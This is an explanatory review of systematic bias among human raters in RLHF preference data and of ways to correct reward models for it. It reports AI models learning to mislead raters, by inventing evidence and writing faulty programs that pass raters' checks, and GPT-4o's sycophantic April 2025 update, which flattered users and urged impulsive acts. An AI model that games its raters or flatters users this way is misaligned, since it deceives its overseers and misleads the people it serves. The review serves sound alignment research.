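# Correcting systematically biased human raters in preference and feedback data for AI training

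## How do human ratings train AI models, and when is a rater systematically biased?

Developers train AI models such as chatbots partly on human judgments. People called raters score a model's answers or pick the better of two, and the developers then adjust the model to write more of what the raters approved of. Many rating mistakes do little harm because they are in different directions and cancel out. A rater is systematically biased when their mistakes tend to be in the same direction. For example, they may repeatedly score too generously, prefer the more confident-sounding answer, or overestimate how much good a piece of advice will do.

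Other fields have long worked on correcting that kind of error. Psychometricians, who study tests and examinations, have statistical models of strict and lenient examiners. Economists have designed payment rules, called peer prediction, that encourage honest reports when nobody can check the answer. Forecasting researchers have methods for adjusting probabilities that tend to be too high or too low. How far these methods apply to AI training depends on how raters' judgments are used to train a model.

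### From judgments to a trained model

Developers usually train AI models on human ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides this process into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on prompts paired with good human-written answers, which teaches it to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments of the model's outputs and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how good people will find an output. Finally, they train the first model further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

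The judgments come in two forms. A rating scores one output by itself, say from 1 to 5, while a pairwise comparison records which of two outputs is better. In *Lecture 8* of an online course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert says that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Even where raters can mark how much better one answer is, developers usually reduce the result to "chosen" and "rejected". Ratings can also be turned into comparisons. The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, was used to form pairs of highly rated and poorly rated answers.

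To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a score r and assumes that the chance of output A beating output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. An output that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of winning, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance.

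The reward model is typically a pretrained language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Developers train it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of the same course that adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and comparisons can reveal only differences between outputs.

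In the last stage, developers train the model to get high scores from the reward model while staying close to where it started, since a model that drifts far enough will produce answers that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues write the objective as the average reward minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model. In the best solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, so a smaller τ lets the reward change the probabilities more.

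Human raters do not supply all of this data today. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes preference data as noisy and often based on language models' judgments. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing reward model and no new human labels for this stage. If the data used to train a reward model is biased, everyone who reuses that model inherits the bias. However, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find human judgment at every stage of training, from curating data to auditing the finished system.

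### Random error and directional bias

A simple model of a single rating is enough to separate the two kinds of error:

rating = quality + bias + noise

Quality is the score the output deserves. Noise is the part of a rating that varies between judgments for no lasting reason, such as a lapse of attention or a slip between a 5 and a 6, and it averages zero. Bias is the part that shifts the rating in the same direction each time.

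Suppose an output deserves a 5 on a 7-point scale. Every rater tends to score it half a point too high, and each rating also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging over n raters divides the variance of the noise by n but doesn't change the bias, so the root-mean-square error of the average is √(0.5² + 1/n).

| Raters | Error from noise alone | Error with a shared bias of 0.5 |
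|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Going from 25 raters to 100 quadruples the cost and reduces the error by about 0.03 of a point. Without the bias, it would have halved the error. The larger pool also makes the average look more accurate than it is, because the usual standard error, which measures only the scatter between raters, falls to 0.1 while the average stays half a point off.

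The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, makes the same distinction in a post called *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The post concerns debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Asking people a question enough times averages out random error, but where people are systematically wrong, the procedure has to use different questions.

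Comparisons behave similarly. The Bradley-Terry model allows for noise by giving the worse answer some chance of winning, and with enough pairs the fitted scores converge. But a bias shifts the scores themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rater who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose a confident tone is worth an extra 0.5 to raters, in units of r. If two answers are equally good, the confident one then wins 62% of comparisons, and a reward model that fits the data perfectly scores it 0.5 higher. With τ = 0.1, the optimal solution in the last stage multiplies the odds of the confident answer by exp(5), or about 148. Real training runs stop short of that optimum, but they can still turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

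Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this to the reward model learning what people approve of. A model trained to score well on it can exploit any gap between what people approve of and what is good. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, add that later human review is least likely to catch the resulting errors. That seems right whenever the reviewers share the raters' blind spots.

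### Severity, centrality, halo and optimism

Psychometricians call two of the most common patterns severity and leniency. A severe rater consistently scores lower than outputs deserve, or lower than other raters do, and a lenient rater scores higher. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) looked for both patterns among 15 trained raters who had scored summaries of news articles on 7-point scales for an OpenAI study. Most were close to average, but raters 2, 6 and 8 were consistently lenient, and raters 4, 10 and 12 tended to be severe. If a severe rater scores one system and a lenient rater scores another, two equally good systems will get different scores.

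These estimates place each rater relative to the others. Most of the 15 raters rarely used the low end of the scale and gave many 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish leave open whether the summaries were that good or the raters failed to tell the score levels apart, which cannot be determined from the ratings alone. The word "severe" can also mislead when the scale measures something bad. In the hate-speech data that *Rating the Raters* (2026) analyses, a severe rater has a higher threshold for hatefulness and so labels fewer comments as hateful.

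Centrality is a preference for the middle of the scale. On a 7-point scale, a rater who uses only 3, 4 and 5 gives a 5 to an output that deserves a 7 and a 3 to one that deserves a 1. These biases of −2 and +2 can cancel out, so the rater's average can be exactly right even though good and bad outputs get ratings that are too close together. Some raters have the opposite habit, extremity, and favour the two ends.

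Halo occurs when a rater's general impression, or one striking feature, influences scores on criteria that should be judged separately. For example, a rater who enjoys a fluent summary might give it a 7 for coherence and then a 6 for factual accuracy, although it misstates the article's main figure. Halo is hard to measure because good writing is often good in several respects, so correlated scores may be fair. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, shows how much the result can depend on the method of comparison. In the first comparison, the models' halo was at or above the range for trained human raters. In the second, which held the scoring instrument fixed, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater.

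An optimistic rater overestimates how well things will turn out, including how useful an answer will be, and so gives it a higher score than they would in hindsight. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 200 people who shopped with the help of a chatbot. Each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about the products only by asking the chatbot. They rated the chatbot out of 5 after deciding, and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met their requirement. The average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 for a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, for one trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account.

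These people were optimistic because the first chatbot's answers exaggerated good features and played down bad ones, not because they were hopeful about everything. Such optimism depends on the outputs as well as the rater, so a correction estimated on one model's answers may not fit another's. A language model standing in for human judges gave the feedback used to train both chatbots. The experiment therefore shows that people overrate a chatbot that slants its answers this way, but not how often human optimism produces one.

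### One rater, a group, or everyone

A rater's bias can be personal, shared by a group, or shared by the whole pool of raters, and hiring more raters helps only in some of these cases.

A rater's personal bias matters most when few people rate each output. If 25 people rate the same summary and one of them scores it a full point too low, the average falls by 0.04 points. If that person is the only rater, the score falls by the full point, and in the OpenAI data many summaries had ratings from just one person. Adding more raters averages out personal biases if those biases differ and centre on zero, but collecting more ratings from the same few people does not.

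Suppose that half the pool shares a background or outlook that leads them to score certain outputs one point too high. The average for those outputs will be half a point too high, and hiring more raters in the same proportions will not correct it. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI reported working with raters of whom roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. These figures show that the pool differed from the general population, but they do not establish a bias in any direction. OpenAI also selected raters for agreement with its researchers' judgments, which can spread the researchers' leanings through the pool. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score depends on whom the developer sampled and how the model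 combines their answers.

Sometimes all raters make the same mistake. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from two-dimensional images as it learned to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of toward the object, because the raters could not tell the difference in the images. Additional raters who saw the same images would have made the same mistake.

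### The Alignment Project's statement of the problem

UK AISI, which funds outside research through its Alignment Project, lists "systematic human error" among the problems it wants solved. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda describes a model that produces text, code or actions, and one or more raters who express preferences about them, with or without stating their confidence. The model is more expert in the task than the raters and any AI systems that advise them. The problem is how developers can use the raters' judgments to align the model and still get outputs that are "ultimately good rather than bad".

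AISI treats this as a problem of mechanism design, which means choosing rules that let limited judges produce a sound result. Its suggestions include weighting judgments by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters' judgments, letting raters talk before they score, giving them more time, and providing AI assistants. Pooling reduces noise, as the table above shows. Confidence weights can reduce a bias only if raters are less sure when they are wrong, and a rater persuaded by a confident tone may be very sure of a wrong judgment.

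The statement also assumes that every output has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can tell what it is right away. This is reasonable for much of what AI models now do. A program, for example, works or fails regardless of what a rater thought when reading it. The assumption can hold even where experts agree on the wrong answer. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. A poll of those physicists would have given a confident but wrong answer, yet a correct answer existed, and experiment and theory eventually revealed it.

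The assumption fails for matters of taste and value. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different chatbot. Developers use preferences in such cases because there is no right answer. Voudouris and colleagues make a similar point about human values in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*. Values vary between people and cultures and change over time, so they offer no fixed target. In these cases the equation above has no single quality term against which to measure bias, and two raters may disagree without either being wrong.

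Many rating forms include both kinds of question. The OpenAI raters scored a summary's factual accuracy by whether the article contained what the summary stated, which anyone could check. They also scored its coherence by how easy it was to read, which depends partly on the reader. Agreement between pairs of raters was 0.50 for accuracy and 0.31 for coherence, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

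## Which directional biases have been found in human feedback?

To show that raters lean in one direction, researchers need a standard to compare the ratings with, ideally an answer key that the raters have not seen. Much preference data has no answer key. In those cases, researchers can show only that raters favour some feature, such as agreement with the user, and must argue separately that raters favour it more often than they should.

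### Agreement and flattery

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether human ratings encourage sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

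The same researchers built a test with known answers from 266 misconceptions. About half came from a podcast and TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common false beliefs. GPT-4 suggested the rest, which the researchers examined. Crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected the misconception and one that argued persuasively for it, and they sometimes chose the false one. The misconception belonged to a hypothetical user, so the false answer did not flatter the person judging it. The result is therefore better evidence that persuasive writing misleads raters than that flattery does.

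Agreeing with a claim is also often correct, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid claims from invalid ones in three datasets. A language model judged whether each claim was valid and graded the answers on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Each figure below is the percentage of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

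| Dataset | Who compared the answers | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. In many pairs the two answers were equally agreeable, and in the HH-RLHF pairs where they differed, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time. Even a preference this weak would matter if all of it were bias. It is worth about 0.35 units of reward in the Bradley-Terry model, which with τ = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by about 35. But some of the preference is deserved, since raters also prefer agreement when the user is right.

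The clearest sign of flattery is the +23.4 for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts. Raters for Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way on such claims, so applying a correction estimated on Chatbot Arena would increase the bias in their data.

These figures are averages for each pool of people, so they don't show whether everyone in a pool leans a little or a minority leans a lot. They also rely on the language model to identify which answers agree inappropriately. Its labels matched the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 examples and a panel of experts on 93% of another 99.

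### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model on 28 April.

OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and an update to GPT‑4o added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy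 in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' positive response. The trial users probably shared the preference that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had rewarded. If so, their approval could not have revealed the problem.

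OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and gives no figures. It changed several things at once, so its account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It also had no set of correct answers to check against, and instead judged the behaviour by its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

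### Confident and hedged wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked which outputs contained factual errors and could look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Outputs in which raters marked a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers did |
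|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The cautious outputs contained fewer errors, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet raters marked more errors in them. In the authoritative outputs, raters marked errors at less than a tenth of the rate that the researchers did.

The researchers concede that their own checks are not strictly unbiased. Pooling the raters' answers may also explain part of the gap. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, four people marked each output and only the most common answer counted, so an error that just one of them noticed was discarded. The figures are averages across raters, so some raters may not have been misled by an authoritative tone even though it misled them on average.

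Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a bias against expressions of doubt but none in favor of expressions of certainty. They searched four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure". Hedged text was preferred 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text that expressed certainty. Plain text did slightly better than text that expressed certainty. In a separate experiment, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements marked as certain. Adding "I'm certain" may not help because plain statements already sound confident.

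This analysis had no answer key, so it could not rule out that the hedged answers were worse. When Zhou and colleagues had nine language models answer exam questions, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the answers that expressed certainty. A rater who marks down hedged answers may therefore be partly right. Like the tone experiment, the analysis averages results over a pool of raters.

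A reward model trained on these datasets preferred plain openings much more strongly, giving them an average score of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap gives the plain version more than a 99% chance of being preferred. The test used openings such as "I think it's" with no answer attached, so it may overstate the model's preference when it scores full answers.

### Answers that only look correct

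In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train small models to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The correct answers for the passages came from people who had worked without a time limit, and an average of 34 tests per program determined whether it was correct.

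Training barely improved the models' correctness, but raters approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. On reading questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, raters' approval rate for the wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. Their approval rate for wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The reading models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming model had learned to write faulty programs that passed the raters' own tests.

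The programming result follows partly from the experiment's design, because Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, a rule meant to imitate raters' habits. The reading result is better evidence of shared bias, because both reward models were based on judgments from people other than the raters who were misled. The second, for example, learned from Chatbot Arena votes. A model that had learned to please one group of people misled another, which suggests that the weakness is common.

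### Checking an AI that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people more than three minutes to check an AI's answers and found that they still accepted many wrong ones. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. In both studies, people knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly. Each question had two options, and the subjects were law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language.

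In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with a chatbot and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the AI gave when asked directly. The probability they put on the AI's answers rose from 53% to 81%. Much of that rise was reasonable, since someone with nothing else to go on should put 75% on the answer of an AI that is right 75% of the time. People moved less towards the AI's wrong answers than its right ones, multiplying the odds of a wrong answer by about 2.2 and of a right one by about 4.5.

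Half the participants first read arguments for both options. They did better than the others on questions where the AI was wrong, but not significantly better overall. Telling people about a possible bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Judged against expert-verified answers, this group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%.

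After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. This is better evidence of bias than deference alone, because good research should lower confidence in a wrong answer. Confirmation bias could explain the result, but the online sources for questions GPT-4 got wrong may also have been misleading.

In the second study, people's confidence in the right answer varied about three times as much between questions as between people, so hiring different raters would probably have helped less than choosing different questions. The published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), cautions that the failure of its two remedies is only weak evidence about other ways of helping people check AI.

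### Rhetorical tricks in AI debates

Debate should help a judge who would otherwise hear only one side, because each AI system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks can still sway the judge. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories. One side accused the culprit named in the story's solution, and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a trick: anchoring the judge on an early piece of information, arguing with logical fallacies, using jargon, or speaking at greater length.

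Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, a trick moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The average may overstate the usual effect of such tricks, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six language models towards the side that used it and none against that side.

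Only 30% of judges could tell which side had used a trick. Those judges were less likely to choose that side (48%, compared with 63% for the others). However, judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been harder to judge.

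Since each person judged only one debate, the experiment cannot show which judges were especially gullible. A larger panel of similar people would still have the same average bias. Liu and colleagues told their models to use the tricks, whereas Wen and colleagues' models learned during training to mislead people.

### The proposal that stress shifts raters' preferences

These biases all depend on what the rater reads, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose one that depends on the rater's condition at the time. They suggest that raters under prolonged psychological strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Raters who work under the same conditions could shift together, and checking whether they agree would then miss the change.

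Suppose that raters make 20% of their judgments under such strain, and that the strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points. A comforting answer that would have won 50% of comparisons then wins 53%. This raises its reward by about 0.12 units, which multiplies its odds by about 3.3 when τ = 0.1. The 20% and 15-point figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured them.

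The proposal is untested. Its support comes mainly from reports of distress among content moderators and people who label harmful material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence from preference raters. They offer an audit framework with five predictions, a set of measures for chatbots' answers and a plan for a pilot study. The pilot would check whether the measures work on publicly available models. It would not show why a model sounds comforting, since its developer could also have chosen that tone deliberately.

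A real test would need either a controlled experiment or records of individual raters' work over time, which are usually proprietary. With either, researchers could detect a shift without an answer key by comparing the same person's choices under different conditions, but they would need some standard to decide which choices were better.

### How much direct evidence is there of leniency and optimism?

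There is little direct evidence that raters are too generous in general. The closest evidence is Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary outputs, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. But the same raters were stricter than the researchers about formatting, marking errors in 3.2% of outputs where the researchers found none. The raters seem to have missed errors that took work to find, rather than being lenient.

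Wen and colleagues' raters also became more lenient as the outputs changed. Before the language model was trained with the Chatbot Arena reward model, they approved 46.7% of wrong answers and misjudged 40.8% of all answers, so their errors were only slightly biased towards approval. After training, they approved 70.2% of wrong answers and misjudged 48.2% of all answers. A fixed correction for each rater would not account for this change. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish identified lenient raters among those who scored summaries for OpenAI, but these raters were lenient only relative to their colleagues.

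Some of the evidence that raters are too lenient comes from tasks unlike scoring a chatbot's answers. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, lists a "positivity bias" among raters' known weaknesses. The studies it cites, from 2008 to 2014, are about people teaching agents in traditional reinforcement-learning environments. These people gave much more positive feedback than negative, which is an error only if the agents' performance didn't warrant it.

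There is even less direct evidence of optimism. Of the experiments described so far, only Liang and colleagues' shopping study compared people's ratings with how their decisions turned out, and the optimism it found came from the chatbot's exaggeration.

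## Which biases survive in pairwise comparisons, and how can they be corrected there?

A rater who scores everything too generously does no harm in a pairwise comparison, because the generosity raises both outputs equally. Favouring optimistic answers still distorts the comparison, because often only one of the two outputs is optimistic. Most reward models learn from comparisons, so their developers need to worry less about lenient raters than about raters who reward the wrong features.

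### Why constant leniency cancels

British exam boards have long asked senior examiners to compare scripts from different boards, to check that a grade means the same thing everywhere. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains why it doesn't matter if some examiners are stricter than others, and credits the proof to a 1978 paper by Andrich. Suppose that a rater's impression of an output depends on its quality q, the rater's leniency L and some noise e:

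impression of A = q(A) + L + e(A)

impression of B = q(B) + L + e(B)

The rater chooses the output that makes the better impression, so only the difference matters:

impression of A − impression of B = q(A) − q(B) + e(A) − e(B)

The leniency L has dropped out, so nobody needs to estimate it. Two examiners can disagree about whether either script deserves a pass and still agree about which is better. A generous mood also cancels if it lasts for the whole comparison. This is useful because even well-trained people use rating scales differently from each other and from one day to the next, as *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) points out.

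Leniency does not cancel when the two scores come from different raters. Suppose A deserves a 5 and B a 5.5. A lenient rater who adds 1 point gives A a 6, and a severe rater who subtracts half a point gives B a 5. A developer who turned these scores into a comparison would record A as the winner. Apart from noise, the gap between the scores is q(A) − q(B) + L₁ − L₂, where q is the score a response deserves and L₁ and L₂ are the raters' leniencies. Averaging over several raters has the same problem if one group scored A and another scored B, because any difference in the groups' average leniency remains.

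Developers can avoid this by comparing only scores that the same person gave, as *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) does. This loses some information, because a rater who gives both outputs a 7 hasn't shown which is better. If few raters have scored the same outputs, developers may instead have to estimate and correct each rater's scale.

The proof also assumes that raters share an idea of quality. In Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays in pairs and produced a ranking with a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. This is strong evidence that their choices fitted a single ranking, but weaker evidence that the ranking was right, because raters who all overvalued long essays could also have produced a very reliable ranking.

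### Why a preference for a feature does not cancel

Examiners might also favour scripts from their own exam board, and comparisons don't remove this bias. Most studies avoided it by not giving examiners those scripts. Bramley describes another approach, fitting a model to everyone's choices and looking for examiners whose choices repeatedly differ from its predictions. This can expose one person's favouritism, but not a preference that all the raters share, because the model's predictions will include it.

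To represent such a preference, let f be the amount of some feature in an output, such as optimism, and let b be the bonus that raters give for each unit of it. The difference between the two impressions, leaving out noise, is then:

q(A) − q(B) + b × (f(A) − f(B))

The bonus raters give a feature cancels only if both outputs have the same amount of that feature. Suppose a candid answer is better than an optimistic one by 0.5 on the log-odds scale used for reward in the Bradley-Terry model. Without bias, the candid answer wins σ(0.5), or 62%, of comparisons. If raters give the optimistic answer a bonus of 1.0, the candid answer falls behind by 0.5 and wins only 38%. A reward model that fits these choices perfectly will score the worse answer higher.

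Comparing answers side by side may even make such a bias stronger. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four language models as judges. They rewrote the losing answer in each pair to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This changed the judges' preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer separately. In another test, the researchers used answers that followed the formatting instructions equally well and told the judges to consider nothing else. The separate scores were tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but judges who compared the answers called a tie in only 2% to 7%. They seem to have chosen on style instead.

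These judges were not people, so the size of the effect may not carry over to human raters. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* used human raters and found that they agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating. Both results could hold for the same raters, because people who share a bias toward assertive answers will agree with each other.

### Adding the feature to the preference model

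One correction is to estimate the bonus and then remove it. The developer adds the suspect feature to the Bradley-Terry model as a separate term:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b × (f(A) − f(B)))

After fitting r and b to the raters' choices, the developer discards b and trains the language model on r alone. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes one such method, ODIN, which splits the reward into a quality part and a length part and drops the length part.

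However, the choices alone do not determine b. In the example above, the candid answer won 38% of comparisons because it was better by 0.5 and the optimistic one had a bonus of 1.0. It would have won just as often if it had been worse by 0.5 and the optimistic one had no bonus, or if it had been better by 1.5 and the bonus had been 2.0. In general, the developer can add any multiple of f to r and subtract it from the b term without changing any predicted probability. More data cannot show which version is right, so the developer has to make a further assumption, such as that quality is unrelated to length.

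If that assumption is wrong, the correction removes credit that the longer answer deserved. Suppose an extra explanation makes an answer better by 0.3, but raters favor the longer answer by 0.8. A developer who treats the whole 0.8 as bias will give the two answers equal scores, when the longer one should win 57% of the time. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing length corrections improved reward models' accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred, but often reduced it on pairs where the longer answer was preferred.

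A mild correction can still be worthwhile. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a moderate penalty reduced the bias and gave the best accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, while a much stronger penalty sharply reduced accuracy. *One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes that length should make no difference between equally correct answers, which is a more precise goal than making length irrelevant everywhere. This can be tested on school mathematics problems, where a solution can be lengthened without changing its correctness. It is harder to judge when a warm answer and a blunt one are equally good.

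Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a reward model and subtracted points for length. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A likely reason is that penalising length discourages hedging.

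Length and flattery may be linked in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, so a length penalty could favour them. But in the training experiment, the penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

Standard tests can miss these side effects. One published correction for length reduced the average correlation between length and reward across a test set from 0.32 to 0.04. But when Lamparth and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, they found that four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of those four the correlation was stronger than before the correction. They also prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction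 from one that overshoots or shifts the bias elsewhere. This holds even if the true quality of every answer is known, because a model trained on the corrected reward will write different answers.

They therefore recommend training a model on the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to select among a model's answers, and then checking for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported all the evidence this requires. Even a full check would miss changes in features that nobody chose to measure.

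### Training on pairs that isolate the feature

Developers can also add training pairs that teach the reward model not to reward the feature. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They first measured how much each feature affected the choices of reward models and people. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it, so that both versions would show the effects of rewriting. They had three people judge each of 100 such pairs per feature, then compared four reward models' choices with the majority choice.

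The reward models scored the longer version higher 60% of the time, while people preferred it 34% of the time. Averaged over the five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. In the models' training data, the features often appeared alongside other qualities. When only one of two answers in that data used jargon, raters chose that answer 54% of the time, but when jargon was almost the only difference, people chose the answer with jargon 21% of the time. Raters may have liked something that tends to come with jargon, and the models learned to reward the jargon itself.

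To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original choice as the winner. They then trained the models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, sometimes adding a few ordinary examples. The average gap between how often models and people preferred the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

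The improvement varied a lot between features. The table shows changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | How often models prefer the version with the feature | How often models disagree with the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
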